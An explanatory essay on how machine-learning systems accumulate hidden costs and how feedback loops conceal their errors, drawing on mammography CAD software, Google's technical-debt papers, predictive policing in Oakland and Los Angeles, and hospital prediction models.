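Many radiologists sincerely believed in the software. Keen's team suggested that they valued its help in finding tiny specks of calcium, and either did not know of the negative studies or did not accept them. Some also valued it for finding more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct. Lehman's team found 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 mammograms with the software and 0.9 without. Doctors disagree about whether finding more DCIS is a benefit, because some cases would never become dangerous and women may have surgery for them anyway.

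Fear of lawsuits probably also helped the software spread, but the evidence is indirect. In a survey of 257 radiologists that Masud and colleagues describe, 55% thought that the software improved cancer detection and 65% thought that it reassured the person reading the mammogram. At least 10% therefore thought that it was reassuring but not that it improved detection. A radiologist who misses a cancer would rather tell a court that the clinic had used the standard software than that it had switched it off. But a patient's lawyer can point to a mark the software made that the radiologist dismissed, so fear of lawsuits could also lead radiologists to avoid the software.

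Equipment purchases are a better explanation of why over 90% of digital facilities already had the software in 2008. Clinics seem to have commonly acquired it along with their new machines. After that it ran on every image unless someone decided to stop it, and nobody at the clinic had much reason to. Medicare had no strong reason to challenge the spending either, since it spent about $34 million on the software for screening in 2008, when screening mammography cost it roughly $1 billion a year. As with Britain's coal wagons, the people who could have made the change would have received little of the saving.

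### The case for the software

Supporters of the software had evidence. Matthew Gromet, a radiologist, reviewed 231,221 mammograms and found that the software raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. He argued that most practices could not afford a second radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British randomized trial of 31,057 women, compared one reader using the software with two readers working without it. A systematic review that Masud and colleagues cite found no difference in sensitivity between the two methods.

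This is a good argument in a country where radiologists are scarce and two of them normally read each mammogram. Japanese researchers judged the software more cost-effective than a second reader, though a British analysis found that training and equipment would cost more than the software saved in reading time. But most American clinics were choosing between one radiologist with the software and one without it.

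Some studies did address that choice by having a radiologist record a decision, then look at the software's marks and record another. One study reported a 19.5% rise in cancers detected, among the largest in any study. With this design, a radiologist who knows the marks are coming may search less carefully the first time. Any cancer missed for that reason and then caught with the marks counts as a success for the software. Lehman's comparison avoids this problem because it includes mammograms that radiologists read without expecting any help.

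Fenton's own team found some evidence in the software's favour. In the Medicare study of 2001 to 2006, women with invasive cancer had 27% higher odds of an early-stage diagnosis if a radiologist had used the software. Earlier diagnosis could save lives. But the clinics that bought the software may have differed in other ways, and another Medicare study, by Killelea and colleagues, found no clinically significant change in stage at diagnosis.

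Much of the dispute about payment is over the size of the benefit. At an average fee of about $15.70, if the software finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women, that cancer costs about $15,700 in fees, which many insurers would happily pay. If sensitivity rises by only one percentage point, the software finds one extra cancer per 20,000 women, at a cost of about $310,000 in fees. If sensitivity does not rise at all, insurers pay the fees and no extra cancers are found.

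### How the separate payment ended

The separate payment ended because the software was widely used, not because of a finding that it didn't work. The American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes that American doctors use, was looking for pairs of procedures that doctors performed together at least 75% of the time, according to *CPT 2017 Radiology Code Changes* (2017) in its newsletter, CPT Assistant. Mammography and the detection software easily qualified, so the association merged them into single codes for 2017. *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), also in CPT Assistant, described the combination as "the current standard of care".

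Medicare kept its own codes for another year but also stopped paying separately for the software. AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* explained that Medicare raised the basic fee for a screening mammogram by less than the payment it removed, so clinics received less overall. A notice from HHS, the US health department, set January 1, 2018 as the date for replacing Medicare's codes. The outgoing screening code covered a mammogram "including computer-aided detection" when the clinic used the software. Clinics therefore got the same fee with or without it, and insurers' spending on the software had become part of the price of every mammogram.

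Merging the billing codes reversed the incentive. A clinic that switched the software off would now keep the whole fee and save 23 seconds per reading. If payment alone had kept the software in use, its use should have fallen from 2017. But the merger also removed the easiest way to check, because claims no longer show whether the radiologist used the software. Researchers had been able to count uses from Medicare claims, which correctly identified 96.6% of the mammograms read with the software when Fenton and colleagues checked them. Keen's last count was in 2016, before the merger took effect.

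### Newer software

Deep-learning programs, which learn to detect cancer directly from large collections of mammograms, have since done much better. The best evidence comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each mammogram, or two if its score was among the highest.

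Radiologists with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% less reading. False alarms were almost equally common in both groups. The final results, in January 2026, covered cancers found between screenings, which are often cancers that screening missed. The AI group had 1.55 of these per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI group did no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

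The trial tested one product in a Swedish programme that already used two readers, so it does not show how much the same AI would help an American radiologist who reads alone.

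## Google engineers describe the hidden costs of machine learning, 2014 to 2015

At a large software company, other programs often read a model's output, so engineers must find and change those programs before they can safely remove the model. An American clinic, by contrast, could switch off its mammography software overnight, because only the radiologist used the marks. Engineers at Google described how connections between programs and models build up. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) warned in a workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, that machine learning lets people build complex systems quickly but often leaves them with huge maintenance costs. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) expanded the argument in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*.

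Technical debt is future maintenance work that people create by building something quickly now. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. If a programmer saves a day by copying the same calculation into five programs, anyone who later corrects the calculation must do so in all five. Sculley and colleagues accepted that there are often good reasons to take on such debt. They worried most about unnoticed debt, because it grows while nobody works to reduce it.

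Both papers report engineering experience at Google, and neither measures costs. Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest supporting code, but they give no data for this and admit that technical debt has no strict metric. Their account is good evidence that experienced engineers ran into these problems, but it can't show how common or expensive the problems are elsewhere.

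### Why engineers can't repair one part alone

Suppose a grocery company trains a model to estimate how many minutes each delivery will take. Deliveries take two minutes per kilometre, plus 15 minutes in the rush hour, and the model has learned this from past orders. An engineer then removes the rush-hour input and retrains the model. Nearly all the rush-hour orders in the data came from 10 km away and took 35 minutes, while nearly all the others came from 5 km away and took 10 minutes. The new model attributes the whole difference to distance, so it adds nearly five minutes per kilometre instead of two. When someone 10 km away orders outside the rush hour, it predicts about 35 minutes for a delivery that will take 20.

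Changing one input to a machine learning model can change how the model uses its other inputs. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Changing a setting or the choice of training data can have the same effect. A company that corrects a fault in its model therefore has to test the whole model again, because the correction may have broken something else.

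One remedy is to split the job among separate models, which works well when the job divides naturally, for example by city. Engineers also average several models' answers to the same question, because their errors partly cancel out. But averaging creates an entanglement of its own. For two models that are right on average, with typical errors *a* and *b* and a correlation *r* between their errors,

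typical error of the average = ½ × √(a² + b² + 2rab)

If two models each have a typical error of 10 minutes and their errors are unrelated, the average of their predictions has a typical error of about 7.1 minutes. If an engineer then reduces one model's error to 9 minutes, but the change makes it go wrong on many of the same deliveries as the other, the correlation between their errors might rise to 0.5. The average's typical error would then rise to about 8.2 minutes, even though neither model had become less accurate.

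Engineers can also compare a model's predictions before and after each change, separately for each city, hour and type of order. This takes less work than rebuilding the system, but they will only find damage in the groups they thought to check.

### Correction cascades

Suppose the delivery model's estimates are always 10 minutes too high. The company starts to deliver hot meals, which take as long to deliver as groceries, and the meals team needs estimates soon. The team trains a second model to adjust the first model's estimates, and it learns to subtract 10 minutes. When the grocery engineers later repair the first model, the meal estimates become 10 minutes too low.

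| For a delivery that takes 30 minutes | First model | Second model's correction | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 40 | −10 | 30 |
| After the repair | 30 | −10 | 20 |
| After the second model is retrained | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The repair makes the meal estimates 10 minutes too low. If a third team has trained its own correction on the meal estimates, that team's estimates go wrong too. Sculley and colleagues call such a chain a correction cascade and warn that it can end in an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse.

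People also come to rely on bugs in ordinary software. But a programmer who corrects an estimate by hand has to write "subtract 10" somewhere, and a colleague can find that line. Nobody wrote or decided on the correction in the meals model, and it may be spread over thousands of numbers inside it.

A team that owns both models can break the deadlock by repairing the first, retraining the second and releasing them together, as the table's last row shows. With three models and three teams, each team has to wait for the one before it. If each retraining takes two weeks, the company must either hold back the repair for four weeks or accept wrong estimates in the meantime. Keeping the known error is then a reasonable choice in any given month, and the company may keep making that choice for years.

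Sculley and colleagues suggest two solutions. The grocery engineers could add an input that distinguishes meals from groceries and train their model on both tasks, although the new input may alter the grocery estimates and the engineers would become responsible for another team's problem. Alternatively, the meals team could do the extra work of building its own model.

The shortcut may still be worth taking. Suppose the correction takes one week to build and a separate model would take eight. If the correction adds two weeks of coordination to every later repair of the first model, the shortcut saves time overall until the fourth repair.

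### Users nobody knows about

The grocery engineers can ask the meals team to retrain its model if they know that the team uses their estimates, but often they don't know. A company may write a model's predictions to a file that anyone inside the company can read, and people with a deadline will use whatever data is convenient. An *undeclared consumer* is a system or team that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing.

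Suppose customer-service staff send a voucher when a delivery will take more than an hour. They notice that the model's delivery estimates are 10 minutes too high, so they set their program to send a voucher when the estimate passes 70 minutes. Once the engineers fix the model, customers who wait between 60 and 70 minutes stop getting vouchers. The staff's adjustment was sensible, but it depended on the estimates staying 10 minutes too high.

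Sculley and colleagues warn that a cut-off set by hand may become wrong when the model behind it changes. The British police software has such a cut-off, so a force that installs a new algorithm may well need to choose a new cut-off. Engineers can instead let a program choose it from test cases, but then somebody has to keep supplying cases with known answers.

Because of undeclared consumers, engineers also can't tell how much withdrawing a model will cost. Suppose withdrawing the delivery model would save the company $100,000, but changing each program that uses it costs $15,000. The engineers know of three such programs, so they expect to spend $45,000 and come out $55,000 ahead. If four more programs use the model but don't appear in the engineers' records, the work costs $105,000 and the company loses $5,000.

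They could switch the model off for a day and wait for complaints, which would reveal the programs that fail immediately. But a program that runs one day a month would have only about a 1-in-30 chance of running during the test, and a program that reuses yesterday's estimate without reporting an error would appear to work. The company may therefore learn the full consequences of withdrawing the model only after it has done so.

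Sculley and colleagues recommend controlling access to a model from the start, so that every user has to register. New users then have to wait for permission, and somebody has to maintain the list. A company that adds the controls late must cut off everyone who hasn't registered, which can cause much the same surprises as withdrawing the model. They also recommend tools that trace data from its source to its users, but these work only if engineers label every source.

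Undeclared consumers can create feedback loops too, in which a model's output changes the data that engineers later use to train or judge it.

### Inputs, glue code and settings

The delivery model also uses data from other teams. Suppose one team supplies estimates of traffic delays that are half as large as they should be. When traffic delays a driver by 10 minutes, the traffic team's estimate is 5, and the delivery model has learned to double it. If the traffic team then corrects its mistake, the delivery model doubles 10 and allows 20 minutes for traffic. Its delivery estimate is now 10 minutes too high, even though nobody has changed the model.

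Sculley and colleagues call this an unstable data dependency. Rolling back the delivery model may not help, because last month's version would also double the corrected figures. The usual protection is to keep the old version of the traffic calculation running until somebody has tested the new one. The company then has to maintain two versions, and the old one becomes increasingly out of date.

Inputs that add little to a model's accuracy are also a risk. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a company changes its product numbers and leaves both the old and the new numbers in a model to ease the transition. A year later someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and the model makes errors because it still relied on them for some products. Engineers can find such inputs by retraining the model without each input in turn, but each check of a model with 200 inputs takes 200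 extra training runs.

Much of the work of replacing a model is in changing the software around it. If the grocery company uses a ready-made machine-learning package, its programmers must write code to convert orders into the format the package accepts and to turn the results into delivery times. This *glue code* is written for the peculiarities of one package, so even testing a rival can become too expensive. The company has created this switching cost itself. Its programmers could put a standard interface between the package and everything else, so that a change of package affects only the interface, but they would have to do this at the start, before knowing whether the company will ever want to switch. Sculley and colleagues add that writing the machine-learning part from scratch may cost less than writing all the glue code.

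Abandoned experiments also make machine learning systems more complicated. Programmers often test a new method by adding an optional branch to a working program, then leave the branch in place afterward. Sculley and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. The loss shows how dangerous old code can be, but it is not evidence about machine learning in particular.

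Settings, or configuration, are just as easy to neglect. They determine which data a model learns from, how it learns and what happens to its output, and in a mature system they can take up far more lines than the ordinary code. For example, if the drivers' phones recorded the wrong times from 14 to 17 September, a setting might exclude those days. An engineer who rebuilt the model without that setting would bring the bad data back. Sculley and colleagues want teams to store settings with the code, check them automatically and have a second person review each change. This takes reviewers' time and slows experiments, so it competes with work that managers find easier to reward. Their broadest recommendation is to give people as much credit for removing inputs and complexity as for improving accuracy.

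### What later researchers measured

The best support for the warnings about data comes from interviews with 53 people in India, Africa and the United States who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection and road safety. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues conducted the interviews in 2020 and reported them in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). They asked about "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes further trouble later. Unlike a correction cascade, a data cascade need not involve a chain of models. Of the people interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

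The most common kind, which 54.7% reported, arose when a system interacted with the physical world. In an Indian road-safety project, a slight movement of a camera could stop the software from detecting traffic violations. Models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed when new images had specks of dust on them. Such problems sometimes took two or three years to appear.

These interviews support the claims that inputs are unstable and that the outside world keeps changing. They can't show how often AI projects fail, because Sambasivan and colleagues recruited people partly through personal contacts and relied on their recollections. They also can't test whether data problems lead to technical debt, because the definition of a data cascade already includes technical debt.

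Other researchers have counted the code comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, often with the word "TODO" or "HACK". Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023) used this method to test the 2015 claims in *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*. They compared 318 open-source machine-learning projects with 318 other projects and found that the median share of such comments was twice as high in the machine-learning projects.

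In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) repeated the comparison with half as many projects of each kind and added 159 projects that use language models.

| | Language-model projects | Other machine learning | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time until removal | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
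| First admission in a file later removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

By this count, machine learning had only 1.27 times as much admitted debt as ordinary software, and even that may be too high. Selvanayagam and colleagues checked a sample from the language-model projects by hand and found that 44% of the comments their detection program had flagged were not admissions of debt. Removing that share cuts the rate from 3.95% to about 2.2%. If 32% of the comments flagged in ordinary software were also false alarms, the rate there would also be about 2.2%.

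These counts therefore give only weak support to the 2015 paper's claim that machine learning has "a special capacity" for technical debt. The table suggests that early shortcuts last, since programmers rarely removed the first one in a file, but they were just as slow to remove it in ordinary software. The language-model projects are also young, so their programmers may still remove more shortcuts.

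There is better support for the warning about configuration. Bhatia and colleagues had to add it as a new category of admitted debt. In programs that use language models, much of the configuration is in the prompts, the written instructions that tell the model what to do. Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, searched a collection of 93,142 program files from January 2024 and found 6,042 comments that admitted debt. They classified 998 of these by hand:

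- 66 concerned prompts, such as "TODO: refine the prompt template".
- 45 concerned settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers.
- 43 concerned frameworks, which are ready-made packages for connecting a language model to other software.
- 27 concerned the cost of using models, or the lack of further training or good examples.

The other 817 comments, or 82%, were not specifically about language models, so most of the admitted technical debt in these programs was probably ordinary.

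Unreviewed changes to prompts can do harm quickly. In May 2025, one such change to the instructions for Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations (Dingler, 2026, *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*). xAI responded by publishing the instructions and requiring a review of every change, much as Sculley's team had advised ten years earlier.

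The 43 comments about frameworks fit the account of glue code, as do 25 of the 143 admissions that Selvanayagam and colleagues classified. In 16 of the 25, programmers were waiting for someone else to update a package, and in the other nine they had worked around a missing or faulty feature. One had written a substitute for Claude 3's tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for a model, because Anthropic had not released an official one. Code like this is useless with another company's model, so it adds to the work of switching. But 25 comments from open-source projects are too few to estimate how much work it adds in a bank or a hospital.

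Entanglement may be worse in language-model agents, because changing an agent's prompt can alter which customer record it edits as well as what it writes. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that each quick fix ties the prompts, tools, stored memory and safety checks more closely together, which makes the next change harder. This is plausible but not yet backed by evidence. *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (2026), a plan for studying the question, reports that nobody had yet examined the technical debt that developers admit to in agents specifically.

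These counts leave out debt that programmers haven't noticed. Dingler thinks most prompt debt goes unnoticed because testing a prompt properly costs money every time. Suppose a company has 200 test cases, runs each five times because the answers vary, and needs four requests to the model per answer. At one cent per request, the 4,000 requests cost $40. Trying a new wording once and reading the answer costs four cents. A programmer who rewords a prompt 25 times a day would spend $1,000 on proper tests or $1 on quick looks, and will probably settle for quick looks. Dingler has no measurements of how much debt this leaves, and the problem should shrink if models get cheaper.

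None of these studies measures undeclared consumers, which are the greatest obstacle to estimating the cost of withdrawing a model. Counting comments can't reveal them, because a model's owners can't admit to a dependence they don't know about. To find them, researchers would have to record what breaks when an organization changes or withdraws a model.

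## Feedback loops that hide a model's errors, 2016 to 2026

An organization usually judges a model by comparing its predictions with what happened. This comparison can mislead once people act on the predictions, because their actions change what happens and what gets recorded. A bank that refuses someone a loan, for instance, never finds out whether that person would have repaid it.

Sculley and colleagues described two kinds of feedback loop in their 2015 paper. In a *direct loop*, a model influences the data that engineers later use to train it. If a bank retrains its lending model only on people who got loans, for example, the model can't learn that it wrongly rejected others. In a *hidden loop*, two systems affect each other through the outside world. If two investment firms use programs that react to market prices, a bug in one program can move prices and change what the other program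 does, although neither firm can see the other's code.

One system can also distort another's data without a full feedback loop. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from the number of flu-related searches, and it overestimated them from 2011 to 2014. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) reports that many people blame Google's own search suggestions, which had started to offer flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu.

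### Predictive policing in Oakland

Lum and Isaac studied predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol. They ran an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American suppliers, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California.

Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income parts of the city as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac estimated from a national health survey that drug users were spread much more evenly. They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

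To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, then fed the larger numbers back into the algorithm the next day. The algorithm predicted with increasing probability that most crime would be in the places it had already targeted. But the 20% was an assumption, so the simulation can't show how strong the feedback would be in a real police force.

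### How a small difference grows

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the loop with a simpler model. A police officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds balls that represent crime records, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. A district with more records therefore gets more patrols.

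Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in neighborhood A and 11% of the time in neighborhood B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would send 52.4% of them to B. They proved that if a model assigns patrols based on the crimes earlier patrols found, they will instead end up going only to B.

The table shows a simplified version with 1,000 patrols per round. After each round, the police replace the old balls with that round's crime records. The numbers are averages, so they don't show random variation.

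| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

Equal patrols in round 1 reveal the true difference between the districts, so the split of patrols in round 2 is right. But B then gets more patrols, which record more crime partly because there are more of them. The software counts those extra records as evidence of a higher crime rate, and the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10% every round. By round 10, the records suggest that B has more than twice as much crime as A.

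This happens much more slowly if the urn keeps every ball. With crime rates this close, B would typically not get 90% of patrols until A's records had grown billions of times over, so the long-run proof has little practical meaning here. Early luck matters more. If the districts have identical crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely.

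Software that learns only from recent records is at greater risk of a feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two Oakland districts using drug-crime estimates, and discarded 1% of the software's records each day. The simulated officer ended up going almost entirely to one district, which would have received 56.7% of patrols if they had been split in proportion to estimated drug crime.

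Their correction is to discard a larger share of the crimes that police find in places they patrol more often. In round 10, 70.2% of patrols go to B, so the police randomly discard 70.2% of the crimes they find there and 29.8% of those they find in A. That leaves about 23 crimes in B and 21 in A, which restores the true ratio of 11 to 10. Dividing the crimes found in each district by the number of patrols there would give the same ratio without losing data.

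Dividing the crime found in each district by the number of patrols there corrects the data only if police know where they patrolled and still patrol both districts sometimes. Ensign and colleagues also assumed that a patrol finds crime at the true rate. If officers look harder for crime in one district, the correction won't remove that bias.

### Does this happen with real police software?

PredPol had a good reply to the Oakland study. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported that the company avoided predicting drug crime because police enforce drug laws selectively. Its software mostly predicted crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report. The Markup (2021) also pointed out that Lum and Isaac had not used any predictions that PredPol had given to police.

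The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a research organization, defended Lum and Isaac's study in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The pair had chosen drug crime because a health survey offered an independent check on police records. Victims' reports can also be biased, because willingness to report crime varies between neighbourhoods.

The feedback loop in predictive policing is weaker when people report burglaries whether or not police are nearby, because extra patrols then add few records. When reported crimes and crimes found by police count equally, the formula from Ensign and colleagues assigns about 60% of patrols to the busier Oakland district instead of 56.7%. This error is modest, but the formula assumes that people in both districts report crime at the true rate. Patrols may also deter burglars, which would reduce the records in that district and send police elsewhere.

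The best evidence from real patrols comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom had co-founded PredPol. Between 2011 and 2013, police in three divisions of Los Angeles received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol. Each day's map came at random from either the algorithm or a police analyst, and officers didn't know which. The ethnic mix of people arrested was much the same on both kinds of day. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also had more crime.

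This result is reassuring about how the algorithm compares with analysts, but both may have sent police to the same over-policed neighbourhoods. The trial also can't rule out a slow feedback loop, because data from days with and without the algorithm went into the same crime records.

Los Angeles police later had trouble telling whether the software reduced crime. The city's police inspector general tried to compare crime with the time officers spent in the predicted areas, but two computer systems gave different times. For one part of the city, one system recorded 3,877 hours in a year and the other 901. The inspector general's *Review of Selected LAPD Data-Driven Policing Strategies* also found that about 74% of visits lasted less than a minute. With records like these, police could not have relied on the correction from Ensign and colleagues.

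The department announced changes to the program seven months later, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported, and dropped it in April 2020. According to BuzzFeed News, the police chief said the reason was the pandemic's effect on the city's finances, not activists' concerns. This is slightly odd, because the inspector general had said in 2019 that the department got the software free.

Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, also gave up PredPol. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions it examined there matched a reported crime. Most small areas have no crime on most days, so this figure means little without knowing how well an analyst would have done. PredPol, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said that it had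 not bought the crime-prediction code.

The Los Angeles and Plainfield police don't seem to have depended on the software. Los Angeles officers mostly drove past the predicted areas, and Plainfield's police said they never used the predictions to direct patrols, so both forces could stop using it with little disruption.

### When a model makes its own predictions come true

The urn is one example of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general definition of the point at which such a model settles. Let D(θ) be the data that people collect after they start using model θ, and let Risk be the model's average error on some data. A model θ\* is *performatively stable* if

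θ\* = the model θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ\*))

If engineers retrain a stable model on the data it helped to create, they get the same model back. The model with the lowest error in use minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)), which accounts for how each candidate would change the data, and it can differ from the stable model.

Suppose a bank charges a group of borrowers more interest when its model predicts that more of them will default, and the extra interest makes more of them default:

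actual default rate = 5% + ½ × predicted default rate

If the model predicts that 0% of the group will default, 5% do. The bank retrains the model to predict 5%, and 7.5% default. After the next retraining, 8.75% default, and the rate keeps rising towards 10%. At 10%, the prediction matches the outcome, so retraining no longer changes the model.

The bank's records now exactly match the model's prediction that 10% of borrowers will default. But if the bank predicted 0% and charged less interest, half as many would default. The model's mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy, would also fall from 0.09 to 0.05. If the bank tried predicting 0%, however, it would see 5% of borrowers default, decide that the model was too optimistic, and retrain it back towards 10%.

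*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. A stable model can still be good, but its agreement with the records is not enough to show this.

### Hospital models that succeed and look worse

A hospital model that predicts risk well can appear to fail because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain warning sign would die without extra care, and doctors give extra care to anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The extra care prevents half the deaths, so the records show only 20% of these patients died. Engineers retrain the model on those records, and it now predicts a risk of 20%. Doctors stop giving the extra care, and the death rate returns to 40%.

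No single prediction is stable in the hospital example, because any prediction above 30% leads to a death rate of 20% and any lower one leads to a death rate of 40%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that some problems have no stable model, and avoids this problem by choosing among several models at random. A random mix of predictions just above and just below 30% would match the hospital's death rate on average. But it would also deny extra care to half the patients, so the hospital should not seek stability this way.

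Akhil Vaid, a doctor at Mount Sinai in New York, and colleagues simulated such feedback loops using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. When they retrained a model that predicted deaths, it lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, meaning it wrongly flagged more of the patients who survived, HealthDay (2023) reported. They also simulated hospitals that introduced one model after another or used several at once. If doctors prevent kidney failure because of one model's warning, for instance, a second model may no longer fit the patients it is used on, which can start a hidden loop. The size of the effect in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors follow the warnings and how well the treatment works.

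Doctors can also influence a model before it makes a prediction. The Epic sepsis model, for example, relies partly on what doctors already suspect.

### Harmful models that look accurate

A model can also look more accurate because it harms patients, if the harm makes its predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people dying of cancer, because of the side effects, and so treats only those predicted by a model to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the model predicts short survival for them and they get no radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped most.

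The survival rates below are invented, and assume equal numbers of patients with each kind of tumour.

| Alive after six months | Before the model, when everyone got radiotherapy | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks people. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model's AUC rises because its use has caused more deaths among patients it predicted would die.

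The hospital could also check calibration, that is, whether 40% of patients survive when the model predicts a 40% chance of survival. This would reveal a problem at first, because only 20% of those with fast-growing tumours survive. But if engineers then retrain the model, it will predict 20% and appear perfectly calibrated. The hospital will keep denying these patients radiotherapy, and the new records will keep matching the prediction, so retraining the model again will not correct the harm.

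The hospital also can't tell from calibration checks whether a change was good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in the simple setting they studied, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment had no effect.

A model's AUC, which measures how well its scores separate patients who have a heart attack from those who don't, can fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another would have a heart attack without treatment, and doctors start treating the first group because of the model's warnings. If the first group's rate falls to 12%, the warnings barely separate the two groups' outcomes, but the treatment they prompted has prevented 18 heart attacks per 100 patients in that group. A hospital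 that withdrew the model for poor accuracy would be making a mistake.

To interpret a change in AUC, a hospital therefore needs to know whom it treated before, whom it treats now, and whether the model predicts a good or bad outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and that patients differ in only one relevant way, so their rules may not work in more complicated cases. The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, although doctors use prediction scores to avoid over-treating some lung-cancer patients with a poor outlook.

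Many hospitals monitor their models mainly for accuracy. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating health AI, recommends evaluating models continuously and also reassessing whether they are useful to doctors. That is better, but to know whether a model helps, a hospital must still estimate what would have happened without it.

### Why the case for withdrawal becomes harder to prove

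Five years after the hospital adopts the radiotherapy model, a doctor suspects that it is doing harm. Nobody with a fast-growing tumour has had radiotherapy there since the model was adopted. The doctor can cite survival rates from before then, but other treatments may have changed since, and the model's defenders can answer that its predictions have been accurate for five years. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one that the data it produces can't prove wrong, and the hospital has no other recent data.

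A feedback loop could also hide a language model's errors. Suppose a company uses a model to answer customers and saves every answer that draws no complaint as training data. The model wrongly tells 100 customers that they can't have a refund. Ten complain, and the other 90 believe it. The company then trains the model on 90 wrong answers that it has recorded as successes. The complaint rate may even fall if customers stop asking for refunds.

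By contrast, everybody could see the errors of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people's tweets in 2016. Users flooded it with offensive messages, it began to produce its own, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Organizations have much less reason to act on errors that leave no visible trace.

### Withholding the model at random

An organization can learn what would happen without a model by ignoring its predictions in some randomly chosen cases. These cases should resemble the rest on average, so a difference in results is probably due to the model. Engineers can also retrain the model on these cases without teaching it the effects of its own predictions. Sculley and colleagues recommended adding some randomness or shielding some data from a model's influence for much the same reason.

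In the radiotherapy example, suppose 1,000 patients with fast-growing tumours arrive each year, and the hospital ignores the model for a random 5% of them and gives those 50 patients radiotherapy, as it used to. One year is then roughly enough to detect that radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40%.

Small effects take far longer to detect. If radiotherapy raised survival only from 20% to 22%, the hospital would need about 3,500 such patients, which would take 70 years. Ignoring the model for half the patients would shorten this to about 13 years, but if the model was helping, many more patients would lose the benefit. In Los Angeles, the algorithm's maps cut crime by 7.4% and the analysts' maps cut it by 3.5%. Even after 510 daily tests across the three divisions, the difference could have been due to chance.

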